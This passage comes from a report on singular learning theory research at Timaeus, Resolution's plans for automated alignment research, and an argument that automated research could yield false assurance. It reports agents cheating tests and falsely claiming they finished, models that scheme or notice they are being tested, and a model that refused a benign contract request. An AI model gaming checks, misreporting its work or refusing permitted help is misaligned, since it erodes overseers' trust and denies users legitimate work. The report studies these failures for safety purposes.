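SLT also predicts which solution a learner should settle on when several are available. A Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting a probability and updates it as data arrives. After n examples, the probability of the region around w* is proportional to exp(−F), where F is the free energy:

F ≈ n · L(w*) + λ · log n

Here L(w*) is the average loss per example. A solution with lower free energy is more probable, so a solution that fits worse can still be more probable if its LLC is low enough.

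Suppose solution A has an LLC of 10 and solution B has an LLC of 12. If they fit equally well, A is about a million times more probable after 1,000 examples, because 1,000² is a million. Now suppose B's loss is lower by 0.01 per example. After 1,000 examples, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 10 units relative to A's, but its extra complexity raises it by 13.8, so A is still more probable. After 10,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 100 and the extra complexity raises it by only 18.4, so B is more probable.

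Timaeus trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on regression problems and reports a similar change. Some first learned a general method and later replaced it with one specialised for the problems in their training data. However, the formula describes Bayesian learning, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. Wang and Murfet (2026) say in *Patterning* that some theory and evidence connect the two, but that the connection is still a hypothesis.

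### Measuring it in real networks

Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with millions of parameters. Researchers instead start at the trained setting and move the parameters around at random. At each step, a program reduces the loss slightly, adds noise, and pulls the parameters back towards where they started. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The settings it visits approximately follow a distribution proportional to

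exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · |w − w*|²)

where β controls how strongly the program prefers a low loss and γ controls the pull towards w*. The estimate of the LLC is then

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the visited settings − loss at w*)

This works for the two one-parameter models. Without the pull, the average loss of the visited settings is 1/(2nβ) when the loss is w² and 1/(4nβ) when it is w⁴. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 and 1/4, as before.

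In its first progress update, in early 2024, Timaeus reported accurate estimates of the LLC for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, which are simplified networks whose true LLC mathematicians can work out. It had also tracked the LLC during the training of a language model with 3 million parameters and a regression model with 50,000. Both learned in distinct stages, some of which did not show up in the loss. In the language model, the stages matched patterns in the text, such as common word pairs and, later, repeated phrases. Timaeus had expected sudden transitions, but some of the stages were gradual.

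A later study measured the LLC for each attention head of the small language model, a component that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. During training the heads took on different roles, such as continuing repeated phrases or matching brackets, and some specialised in code or in ordinary prose.

By early 2025 Timaeus had applied these methods to models with billions of parameters. It had worried that larger models would need far too many samples, but found that a few hundred from a handful of runs often gave consistent results. But consistent results can still share an error, and for larger models there is rarely a known answer to check them against.

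Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, made such a comparison in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters. They used interventions to find the components that the model needs to close brackets correctly. They then estimated the LLC of all 144 heads and other components and compared the ranking with the effect of switching each one off. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. It fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, although the researchers hadn't identified the responsible components there.

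They also found a problem with the standard sampling method. At the usual settings, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the surroundings of the trained model. Pulling the samples back toward the trained weights strongly enough to prevent this made the pull itself dominate the result. Ji and colleagues therefore kept only samples that preserved the predictions. In that region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and terms like w⁴ contributed about 0.03 per cent of the estimate. Ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without SLT, accounted for nearly all of it. The finding comes from one model on one artificial task, but it weakens the case that SLT's extra mathematics is needed close to a trained model.

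### Susceptibilities and spectroscopy

An LLC is a single number for a model or component, so it can show that something has changed but not what. Timaeus developed susceptibilities to get more detail. A susceptibility measures how a model component responds to a small change in the data distribution. The term comes from physics, where it can describe how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a magnetic field.

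For a component C and a token y (a word or part of a word) that follows a context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ_xy − L)

φ_C is the rise in the model's overall loss when only C's parameters move, ℓ_xy is the loss on this one token, and L is the average loss over all tokens. Researchers move the parameters at random as before, record these quantities at each step, and compute the covariance, which measures whether they rise and fall together. If φ_C is high whenever the loss on the token is unusually high, giving the token more weight in the data would make those parameter settings less probable. That would lower the average of φ_C, so the susceptibility is negative. This method lets researchers estimate the effect of changing the data without retraining the model.

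In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied this to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters. They took 780,000 tokens in context from 13 kinds of text, including code, legal documents and scientific papers. For each token they computed one susceptibility per attention head, then looked for groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities. Chemists do something comparable when they infer a substance's structure from the frequencies of light it absorbs.

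They found 510 clusters. Some clusters distinguish between uses of the same symbol, so an asterisk for multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics. Others group different tokens with the same function, such as the letters h, u and y when they are variables after a multiplication sign. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90 per cent of their members.

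No sparse autoencoder features were available for the 14M model, so the researchers compared the clusters with features from Pythia-70M, a larger model of the same family. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature. Two methods that work differently are unlikely to agree this often by chance. But both could be picking up patterns in the text without showing much about how the model uses them, and Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate.

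The clusters also held together when the researchers measured the same tokens in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But when they searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. A more capable model presumably responds to more patterns, so the decline may mean the method becomes less sensitive as models grow. The researchers suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that overlapping patterns may blur the clusters.

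### Patterning: choosing data to get an algorithm

If susceptibilities predict how a change in data affects a model, researchers can also work backwards from the effect they want. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let μ be a list of measured properties of the model and h a list of weights on the training data. For small changes, and leaving out a scale factor,

dμ = χ · dh, so dh = χ⁺ · dμ

where χ is now a table of susceptibilities and χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which gives the smallest change in the weights that has the desired effect. For example, suppose that one property has a susceptibility of 3 to one training example and 1 to another. To raise the property by 1, the formula increases the weights by 0.3 and 0.1, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.

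Wang and Murfet first tried this on the small language model with 3 million parameters. Like many language models, it develops an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that continue repeated phrases. If "the cat" appears early in a text, the circuit makes "cat" more likely the next time "the" appears. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to the circuit, then retrained the model with different weights on those tokens. With a weight of zero, the circuit hardly formed. With two or four times the normal weight, it formed earlier and became stronger.

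Their other experiment is closer to the alignment problem. They trained transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, but left out of the training data every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order. A model could then get a perfect score either by checking the nesting or by counting. Its answers on the omitted strings show which method it learned. With the original data, 100 models classified 31 per cent of these strings correctly on average, and most of the models were counting. Wang and Murfet then added training examples that they had linked to one method or the other using susceptibilities. With one set of additions, all 100 new models learned to count. The other set raised the average score to about 50 per cent, so more models had learned to check the nesting.

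This is a striking amount of control, because both solutions classify all the added examples correctly. But only one of the two interventions worked as predicted. The examples meant to discourage counting should have raised the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and produced the desired outcome because the nesting solution's LLC fell further. The researchers suggest that the prediction failed because their changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones.

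In *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026), Wang, Donoway and Murfet, who had by then joined Resolution, moved to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. This one had a known fault that reward models tend to share, a preference for long and heavily formatted answers even when these are wrong. The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected this bias, reweighted the pairs, and trained the model again.

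| Test | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy after patterning |
|---|---|---|
| The worse answer is longer or more formatted | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| The better answer is longer or more formatted | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| A separate benchmark, RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The model relied much less on style. The gap in accuracy between the tests where style misleads and those where it helps fell from 45 percentage points to 17. The model did not get better at judging content, since its accuracy on answers of equal style hardly changed. Reweighting the pairs by length alone did far worse, so the susceptibilities reflected more than length.

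Patterning had one serious side effect. On questions that a chatbot should answer instead of refusing, accuracy fell by 44 points in the tests where the good answer was the longer one. Patterning had given little weight to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, and the researchers suspected that this caused the drop. When they restored the normal weights, about two-thirds of the loss disappeared. Being able to trace a fault to particular training examples may turn out to be as useful as the correction.

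The weights also worked on the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter models in the same family, but had only a small effect on a model from a different family. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. A rival method, SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining, achieved a similar gain of 13.2 points on a different model. The results may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers used the same benchmark to define the bias and to measure the improvement, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings.

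### Which steps are repetitive and which need new mathematics

Much of this work means running the same procedure many times. Sampling needs a lot of computing power but little thought once the settings are right. Finding the settings is tedious, because a step size or a pull that works for one model may fail for another. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which researchers plot the loss at each sampling step and judge by eye whether it has become stable. They have many plots to inspect because they want settings that work at every stage of training. An agent could run these trials and reject the obvious failures, but that isn't enough, because sampling can go smoothly and still explore the wrong region, as Ji and colleagues' criticism shows.

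AI systems already help inspect clusters. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled all 510, and the researchers reviewed the labels. Patterning is also repetitive, since researchers have to try many targets and strengths and retrain a model for each promising combination. Most of this work can be checked, but someone still has to decide whether a cluster's theme reveals anything about the model.

Other research develops the theory. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) examines whether susceptibilities reflect the structure of an algorithm. It studies Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer whose workings are known exactly. Some of these machines follow entirely separate paths for the strings they accept and the strings they reject. The paper proves that this separation leaves a recognisable pattern in the table of susceptibilities. Certain blocks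 of the table have a rank of at most 2, which means that every row in the block is a combination of the same two rows. The paper also proves that a symmetry in the machine's rules produces a matching symmetry in the table.

The paper combines both kinds of work. A program can compute susceptibilities for 38,019 small machines, and a proof checker could in principle verify a formal version of the theorems. But somebody first had to decide that path separation was worth defining and find a version of it with a provable effect on the susceptibilities. Snikkers and colleagues also constructed a small example in which susceptibilities detect something that curvature cannot. This partly answers the doubt raised by the test on Pythia-1B, by showing that the extra mathematics can matter, though not that it matters in language models.

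Other gaps in the theory affect the practical work directly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good guarantees about how closely the sampling method follows its intended distribution. Their changes to the data were also far too large for the patterning formula to be reliable, so its success at that scale is an experimental finding that the theory does not explain. In 2024, Timaeus planned to develop a theory of how a model's internal structure affects its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and expected this to require substantial progress in SLT.

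Faster agents would therefore help with some of Timaeus's problems more than others. In early 2024 Timaeus said it was short of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects, which matches Africa's view of the whole field. It also wanted more computing power to run experiments faster. A year later it expected automation to speed up both its theory and its experiments during 2025.

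### Whether the tools make frontier models safer

The main doubt about this research is whether it will improve the safety of the most capable models. Timaeus itself wrote in early 2025 that confirming SLT's predictions did not establish that the theory would make a difference to safety. It hoped to demonstrate concrete improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months. Two projects with the UK AI Security Institute were meant to contribute. In one, researchers studied whether SLT could distinguish a model that had memorised the answers to a test from one that had learned the skill. In the other, they looked for limits on how far a thief could compress a stolen model.

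Progress towards frontier models has been slower. In January 2026, Gordon and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated susceptibility analysis at frontier scale. The correction of the reward model eight months later was a practical result, but the model was fairly small and its fault was mild.

Timaeus answers that present-day applications mainly serve to test and improve its methods on real systems, and that the larger benefit will come later. Developers already align models by choosing training data, without knowing how patterns in that data turn into algorithms inside the model. This ignorance will become more dangerous as systems become more capable, so Timaeus thinks a theory of the process is worth several years of work. Wang and colleagues add that a preference for long answers is a good early test, because developers who can't control something so simple have little reason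 to think they can control what matters more.

The argument supports doing the research, but success on the early test is weaker evidence than failure would be. To use patterning, developers must be able to measure the property they want to change. They can measure a preference for long answers directly by writing thousands of test pairs. They have no such tests for a hidden aim that affects behaviour only when nobody is watching, and an LLC or a cluster of similar tokens is useful only if someone can show that it is connected to that aim. Wang and Murfet say that the connection between what they measure and safety needs further study.

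## How Timaeus and Resolution plan to use automation

In early 2025 Timaeus, then an organisation of eight people, predicted that automation would speed up its work within the year. In June 2026 its leaders helped found a much larger organisation, partly because they thought small non-profits would struggle to pay for the engineering that automation needs.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus had already given AI systems some repetitive work, such as labelling clusters of tokens. This is AI assistance with a single task, which is much more limited than using agents that propose and test their own ideas.

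In May 2025 Jesse Hoogland, one of Timaeus's leaders, argued that safety methods should get better as people spend more computing power on them, because methods that don't will fall behind as AI systems grow. He based this on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods able to use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Hoogland also adopted a division of labour from Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Theorists work out what a method would converge to with unlimited resources, and experimenters check whether real training comes close enough for the theory to apply.

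Automating research doesn't guarantee that its results will meet Hoogland's condition, because agents might discover a method that stops improving after a fixed amount of computing.

On 10 June 2026, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced in *Sequent* a new non-profit that would combine theory, experiments and automation. Its founders included Irving, who had worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind before joining the British government, and Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. The other founders were Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus, and Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the Institute's Alignment Team.

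The founders dropped the name after two weeks because they discovered that a friend had launched a company called Sequent about a month earlier. They chose Resolution instead. The new name refers to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, a technique that rewrites a singular shape in a form that is easier to analyse.

The founders joined forces because each group's research has a gap that the other's might fill. According to Resolution, SLT may show which knobs to turn during training, and when, but not what to set them to. In patterning, for example, someone still has to choose the change they want in the model. Scalable oversight could help with that choice.

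Scalable oversight in turn needs a theory of learning. An oversight method may have a safe equilibrium, a state in which the AI systems behave well and none gains by changing its behaviour. The equilibrium is useful only if real training reaches it, and learning theory might show which equilibria training reaches.

### Confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence

Resolution thinks that AI companies' safety methods are mostly reactive. Developers find a fault and fix it, which often works, but they have no principled way of knowing when the fixes will fail. Resolution wants what it calls a priori confidence, which means having good reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligence, to expect it to behave well. Those reasons would have to support the claim that good behaviour in situations developers control, such as training and tests, carries over to situations they don't, such as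 long real-world tasks.

In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving gave an example of trained behaviour that didn't carry over to a new task. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that the team had trained to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. After the team taught it to write poetry, it still avoided racism when answering questions but readily wrote racist poems.

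The interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models should generalise better. Irving thought this might be true but said developers shouldn't rely on it as heavily as they do. He gave the example of a recent Claude model that had just refused to help him with a rental contract because it mistook the request for a cyberattack. Anecdotes like this are weak evidence about superintelligence. Irving's stronger argument is that developers have tested their methods only on systems that people can still mostly supervise, and those methods may stop working when people no longer can.

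Resolution is looking for two kinds of reasons, one of which is a better scientific understanding of how networks learn. If a theory let researchers rule out certain outcomes based on the training data and procedure, some alignment problems would disappear.

The other is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method becomes safe enough when certain resources are large enough. If N stands for the amount of training and data, and δ for the risk that people are willing to accept, such a guarantee could take the form

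Pr(unsafe behaviour after training with N) ≤ δ for every N ≥ N₀

This is a precise version of Hoogland's condition, since more computing power eventually brings the risk below the limit. But a proof that some N₀ exists may not show how large N₀ is, and it could be more than anyone can afford.

Theorists have guarantees like this for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution isn't trying to prove one for networks. It plans to prove theorems that assume something about training, such as that it finds the best available strategy, and then make real training fit those assumptions as closely as it can. Confidence in the results would be limited by how closely real training fits the assumptions.

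### Why theory might allow more automation

Resolution reasons that if AI can eventually do all human intellectual work, it can also do alignment research. But AI may reach that point too late, after the systems doing the research have become misaligned. Resolution therefore wants to get as much research as possible from earlier systems.

It gives two reasons for trying in 2026. Coding agents had improved so much since late 2025 that they could run experiments, and models had begun to do some research mathematics. In one case, AI disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

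Someone still has to decide which theorems and experiments are worth the effort. Resolution thinks that machines can acquire this research taste, but that the best human researchers currently have much more of it. It adds that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Agents without taste could produce many proofs and experiments that look like progress but lead nowhere, so the main difficulty is telling which results are real progress.

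Resolution plans to use theory and experiments together to guard against false progress. Scientists commonly build a theory to explain some results, derive predictions from it and test them. In automated research, this provides two separate checks, because a wrong idea may pass an experiment but fail when an agent tries to prove it, or the other way round.

To see how much a second filter could help, suppose, with made-up numbers, that agents produce 1,000 claims, of which 50 are true. Experiments pass 90 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones. Attempts at a proof then pass 80 per cent of the remaining true claims. How many false claims pass the proof stage depends on whether the two filters make the same mistakes.

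| Stage | True claims left | False claims left | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After experiments | 45 | 190 | 19% |
| After proofs that pass 10% of the remaining false claims | 36 | 19 | 65% |
| After proofs that pass 50% of the remaining false claims | 36 | 95 | 27% |

The third row assumes that the filters' mistakes are mostly independent. In the last row, the filters often share a mistake, as they would if both relied on the same bad definition. For example, if researchers define deception too narrowly, an agent could correctly prove that a training method removes deception under that definition, and experiments could correctly find none, while the model still deceives people in ways the definition leaves out.

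Another reason Irving expects theory to help is that he thinks it may be easier to automate than experiments, even though it looks like the more human part of the work. Models learn fastest on tasks whose results can be checked, such as proving theorems. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which research directions look promising, and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds, though these figures are rules of thumb.

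The argument is strongest for formal proofs, but Resolution expects its agents to do informal mathematics at first. An agent can translate an informal proof into a formal language, but a person then has to check that the formal statement still means what they intended. Resolution also concedes that its theories will describe simplified models, so an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof provides.

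Theory therefore still needs expert judgement, though it may need less of it. Experts have to interpret many experiments one at a time, but if a hundred theorems rest on the same definition and assumptions, they can concentrate on those. A mistake there would affect all hundred.

### One conjecture through both filters

Debate is a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who couldn't settle the question alone. Its supporters hope that lies will be easier to expose than to defend. The following example is invented but illustrates a real problem with debate.

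Suppose an agent conjectures that the honest side always wins if the judge can check any single step of an argument. The dishonest side presents an argument with n steps, one of which is wrong. The honest side names a step and the judge checks it.

The agent first runs an experiment with four-step arguments. The honest side finds the wrong step 90 per cent of the time, and the agent attributes the remaining failures to a weak model. If experiments were the only test, the conjecture might pass.

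A second agent then tries to prove it and fails, because nothing in the conjecture ensures that the honest side can find the wrong step. The agent introduces q, the probability that it does, and assumes that the honest side otherwise picks a step at random. Then

Pr(honest side wins) = q + (1 − q)/n

The honest side wins 92.5 per cent of the time with four steps and q = 0.9, but only about 5 per cent of the time with 400 steps and q = 0.05. The conjecture is false, but the agent can prove the weaker claim that the honest side wins with a probability of at least q.

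The researchers now know what to measure, so they have agents plant errors in arguments of increasing length and record how often the honest side finds them (q). If q stays high, the weaker conjecture has passed both filters and is useful for arguments of this type. If q falls, the theorem is still true but guarantees little, and the researchers need a different form of debate.

Experiments with people had already exposed the problem. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answer. She fixed several weaknesses in the rules but couldn't fix one. Dishonest debaters could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the flaw was. When the honest debater said there must be a flaw somewhere, the other could ask where. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments, and Irving says nobody has a good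 solution to them. In this case the experiments came first and the mathematical description followed, so the filters can work in either order.

Theory is useful here partly because researchers can't yet run experiments on superintelligent debaters. Irving says today's models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours and a superintelligence presumably could too. A formula can describe a 400-step debate before any model can hold one. But it can't predict q for a superintelligence, whose errors may be much harder to find than the ones researchers plant, so people would have to judge how far the measured values of q apply.

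### The planned workflow

Resolution expects much of the work to be mundane. Its researchers will use coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, with shared prompts and instructions for recurring tasks. A tool will let an agent have a model from another family check its work, which makes sense because models from different companies are less likely to make the same mistakes. Ordinary software tests will show whether programs work, and side-by-side comparisons can show whether a new prompt or procedure improves the results.

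Resolution plans to start with a workflow closer to normal programming with agents than to the AI work on the Erdős problems. People and machines would take turns and gradually build up one large piece of work. In the Erdős work, people developed the system interactively, then let it run by itself on a large set of well-defined problems.

Irving pictures theory research in which people mostly choose the definitions and decide how to describe a problem mathematically. Agents then expand this into conjectures, prove them or find counterexamples, and run numerical experiments. For example, he would like a simple mathematical model of how companies train AI systems. A company trains a model on a large body of text, uses it to produce more data, trains it on that data and repeats the process. The mathematical model might reproduce some odd effects found in experiments, such as one AI model's preference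 for owls passing to another through lists of numbers. If it did, researchers could use it to study which training methods preserve good behaviour.

A person would have to choose what this model leaves out, and agents could explore the model's consequences. The GPT-2 project above divided the work in much the same way.

Resolution also wants its models to acquire better taste in research. It compares this to giving some successful young researchers larger laboratories to run, so that their judgement guides more work. It plans to bring experts together, give them many chances to judge research, and collect data that models can learn from. It admits that nobody is sure how to transfer taste to models deliberately. If the experts share a blind spot, the models may learn that too.

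Agents would also do better work if they knew what researchers had discussed and rejected. The easiest way to achieve this would be to give them access to every conversation, but Irving thinks this would be dystopian and would push people to use private messages. He wants staff to decide what they share with agents and to be able to hold meetings without them. Agents will therefore continue to lack some unpublished knowledge.

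A job summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives some idea of the engineering involved. Research engineers would build AI assistants, systems for running many experiments, and tools that translate mathematics into formal language. The translation tools would help with the weak point of the proof filter.

### Staff, money and a portfolio of bets

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. By early August 2026 it was approaching 30, according to a recruiting notice in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

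Resolution's founders hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, and at least ten times as much if the approach worked. The philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, its only initial funder, awarded it $160 million six weeks after their first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. Timaeus had about $2.5 million for 2025.

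Resolution will spend the grant on researchers, AI model usage, and processors for small and medium experiments, and it plans no large training runs. A small part will go to other organisations' research and to infrastructure that the whole field uses. A large organisation can afford better security. This may matter because AI companies now keep some of their most capable models from general release and may not share them with outsiders who can't protect them.

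The research directors will report to Irving but have considerable freedom over what their teams study and whom they hire. This is meant to keep some advantages of small groups, such as focus and strong opinions, while everyone shares the same tools. In the interview, Irving listed six initial areas: learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations and philosophy. Research on personas is about how traits in a model's behaviour are linked, such that training one also changes others.

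The founders don't expect every bet to succeed, and Irving says that important results from a single area could justify the whole organisation. If each of the six had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

These odds are only an illustration, and the bets aren't independent, because they all depend to some extent on useful agents arriving before superintelligence. If the chance of that were one half, and every bet failed without it, the overall chance of a success would fall to about 23 per cent. A portfolio therefore protects Resolution much less against running out of time than against choosing the wrong theory.

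A success might be a proof or a small experiment showing that one training method overcomes a certain obstacle and another doesn't. Resolution would then advise AI companies to try the better method on their own systems. It also considers finding an obstacle a valuable result, because that could show that developers need to slow down. The founders didn't join an AI company partly because they thought it would be easier to raise the alarm from outside, and that a company would pull them towards the same urgent, mostly experimental work as everyone else. In *Import AI 461*, Clark welcomed their independence, although he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that Resolution would have to criticise.

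### Doubts about the plan

Resolution isn't confident that automation will work in time, even if none of the AI systems are scheming. Models make mistakes, and some will be very hard to catch in work that depends on taste. Resolution refers readers to Bowkis and colleagues for a fuller account of this danger. Irving, who now leads a large attempt at automated alignment research, helped publish that paper, which makes one of the strongest arguments against relying on this approach.

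Irving thinks that superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two to three years, and he wants AI development to slow down now. His plan could still work in that time if the missing ideas are fairly simple. He points out that few people have tried to find a good mathematical description of, for example, a system that reasons quickly but relies on rules of thumb. He thinks progress on this might take six months or a year. If alignment needs decades of deep theory, he expects much less progress. His hope is reasonable because the field is young, but there may be no easy results to find.

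Readers who replied to the launch mostly approved. One urged Resolution to also study alignment targets (what a very capable AI system should aim for), because the choice of target affects the rest of the research. The founders had acknowledged a similar gap when they said that SLT might provide ways to adjust an AI system but not show which adjustments to make.

The founders also raised the objection that experienced researchers are scarce, and a large, well-funded organisation may take them from smaller ones. Resolution doesn't plan to train early-career researchers, although it thinks new ideas will become more valuable once agents can carry them out. If Africa is right that the field is short of people who can frame questions, this problem is more serious. The founders hope that partner organisations will train younger researchers, and they have asked for other suggestions.

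Some people inside the organisation have doubts too. In September 2026, Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announced a group that will work on a theory of minds, including how they form concepts and when they can trust one another. Its members joined partly to see whether AI could speed up their research, but Gillen isn't sure how much it will help. He worried that Resolution's work on automation might also improve AI capabilities, though his best guess is that it will only make good use of existing models. He also thinks efforts to delay superintelligence are generally more important than technical safety work, most of which he expects to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon.

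Gillen's group is a hard test for the plan because much of its work is finding the right concepts. By contrast, the September study in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet corrected a reward model had numerical scores from the start. Success with agents on projects like that study wouldn't show that agents can help find the right concepts.

Resolution is also hiring philosophers to study that problem. In its job advertisement, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, Resolution asks which conceptual work people can safely give to models, how they should oversee it, and how they could check the results. It leaves open whether researchers should delegate such work at all.

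## The case that automated research would give false assurance

A company that automates its alignment research will eventually use that research to decide whether to deploy its next system. In a May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues argue that the company could get this decision badly wrong while feeling sure of it, even if none of its AI agents is trying to mislead anyone. The paper examines a plan similar to those of Leike and Carlsmith, in which each generation of AI systems helps make the next one safe.

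### What the research has to deliver

In their sketch, the developer begins with Agent 0 and confirms that it isn't scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to align Agent 1 and assess the result. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the work on Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. The developer hopes each step is small enough for the existing agents to manage.

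Each round has to end in an overall safety assessment, which here means an estimate of

P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | all the evidence)

The estimate must be high enough to justify deployment, and it must be calibrated, so that about 99 in 100 systems given a 99 per cent estimate are free of scheming. Because Agent N+1 will do research too, the assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge its research. Small risks add up over the generations. If each assessment had an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly clearing an agent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one mistake in ten generations would be about 18 per cent.

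Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody notices. They leave aside the possibility that people and agents might know they have failed to find a way to align the next agent, in which case the developer can stop. They also leave aside the possibility that a scheming agent might deliberately sabotage the research. Evidence that today's agents have no hidden aims therefore doesn't answer their argument.

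### Judgements that nobody can check in time

The argument depends on the claim that a safety assessment requires fuzzy judgements on which people make systematic mistakes. Someone has to judge how much substitutes such as honesty tests reveal about a powerful model, and how strongly the combined evidence supports the conclusion. Throughout the programme, someone also has to decide which lines of research deserve more resources and whether the work has left out anything important.

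Scientists have often held false beliefs for a long time. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because researchers kept testing its claims. Testing works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

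Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to recover. The surest way to discover that an assessment was too optimistic is to deploy the system and see it cause harm, which might be catastrophic. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to get the difficult judgements right the first time.

That conclusion is too strong for the early generations. A misaligned agent weaker than a person will probably do limited damage, and its developer can learn from the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or are obviously deceptive. The conclusion applies much better once a system could do irreversible harm. By then, the developer will be relying on methods it has tested only on weaker systems.

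Some difficult judgements are hidden in tasks that seem checkable. For example, a developer might have an agent search a model for bad behaviour and report the number of failures. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret ambiguous transcripts and how to present the results. Most of these choices probably matter little, but a person who receives only the final number can't tell which ones mattered.

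### Why agents' errors may be harder to catch

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research also contains errors, but they claim that errors in automated research will be harder to find. One reason they give is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

Suppose, for example, that an agent's work contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 10 per cent of the subtle ones, so they find 82 errors and miss 18. The developer then trains the agent on their feedback, which removes 90 per cent of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones.

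| | Errors in the work | Errors reviewers find | Errors reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 82 | 18 |
| After training | 19 | about 9 | about 10 |

The work has improved, but by less than the reviewers think. They find about a ninth as many errors as before, but they still miss just over half as many. If training also taught the agent to make weak arguments more persuasive, the reviewers could miss more errors than before.

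Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. The file named scheming_test.py, mentioned above, is an easy case because a person can see the problem once someone points it out. But models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very faint clues, so a model might realise it is being tested because the test reads as if an AI system wrote it. A human reviewer wouldn't know which words gave this away.

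Later, agents may defend their methods with arguments that people can't follow at all. A method for aligning superintelligence could depend on concepts that people don't have, or on patterns in more data than anyone could read. People would then have to reject a method that might be sound or accept it on trust.

The amount of research makes all this worse, because agents can produce papers much faster than people can read them, and hurried reviewers miss more. So far, people have invented the measures that agents try to score well on, as in Anthropic's experiment with nine agents, but agents may start to invent them too. If an agent invents a flawed measure and nobody notices, the flaw affects every later study that uses the measure.

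There is some evidence that current models misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These figures show that agents given impossible tasks sometimes produce work that looks better than it is. They don't show that reviewers would miss it, since the developers had to catch the cases to count them. Researchers have begun to run experiments on how often reviewers catch flawed research.

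### Ten checks with one blind spot

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Together, the papers make a strong case if they are independent. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI assistants behave, such as the idea that training selects one character from the many a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, all ten could fail at once.

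A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a system has a dangerous flaw, and ten checks each have a 10 per cent chance of missing it. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

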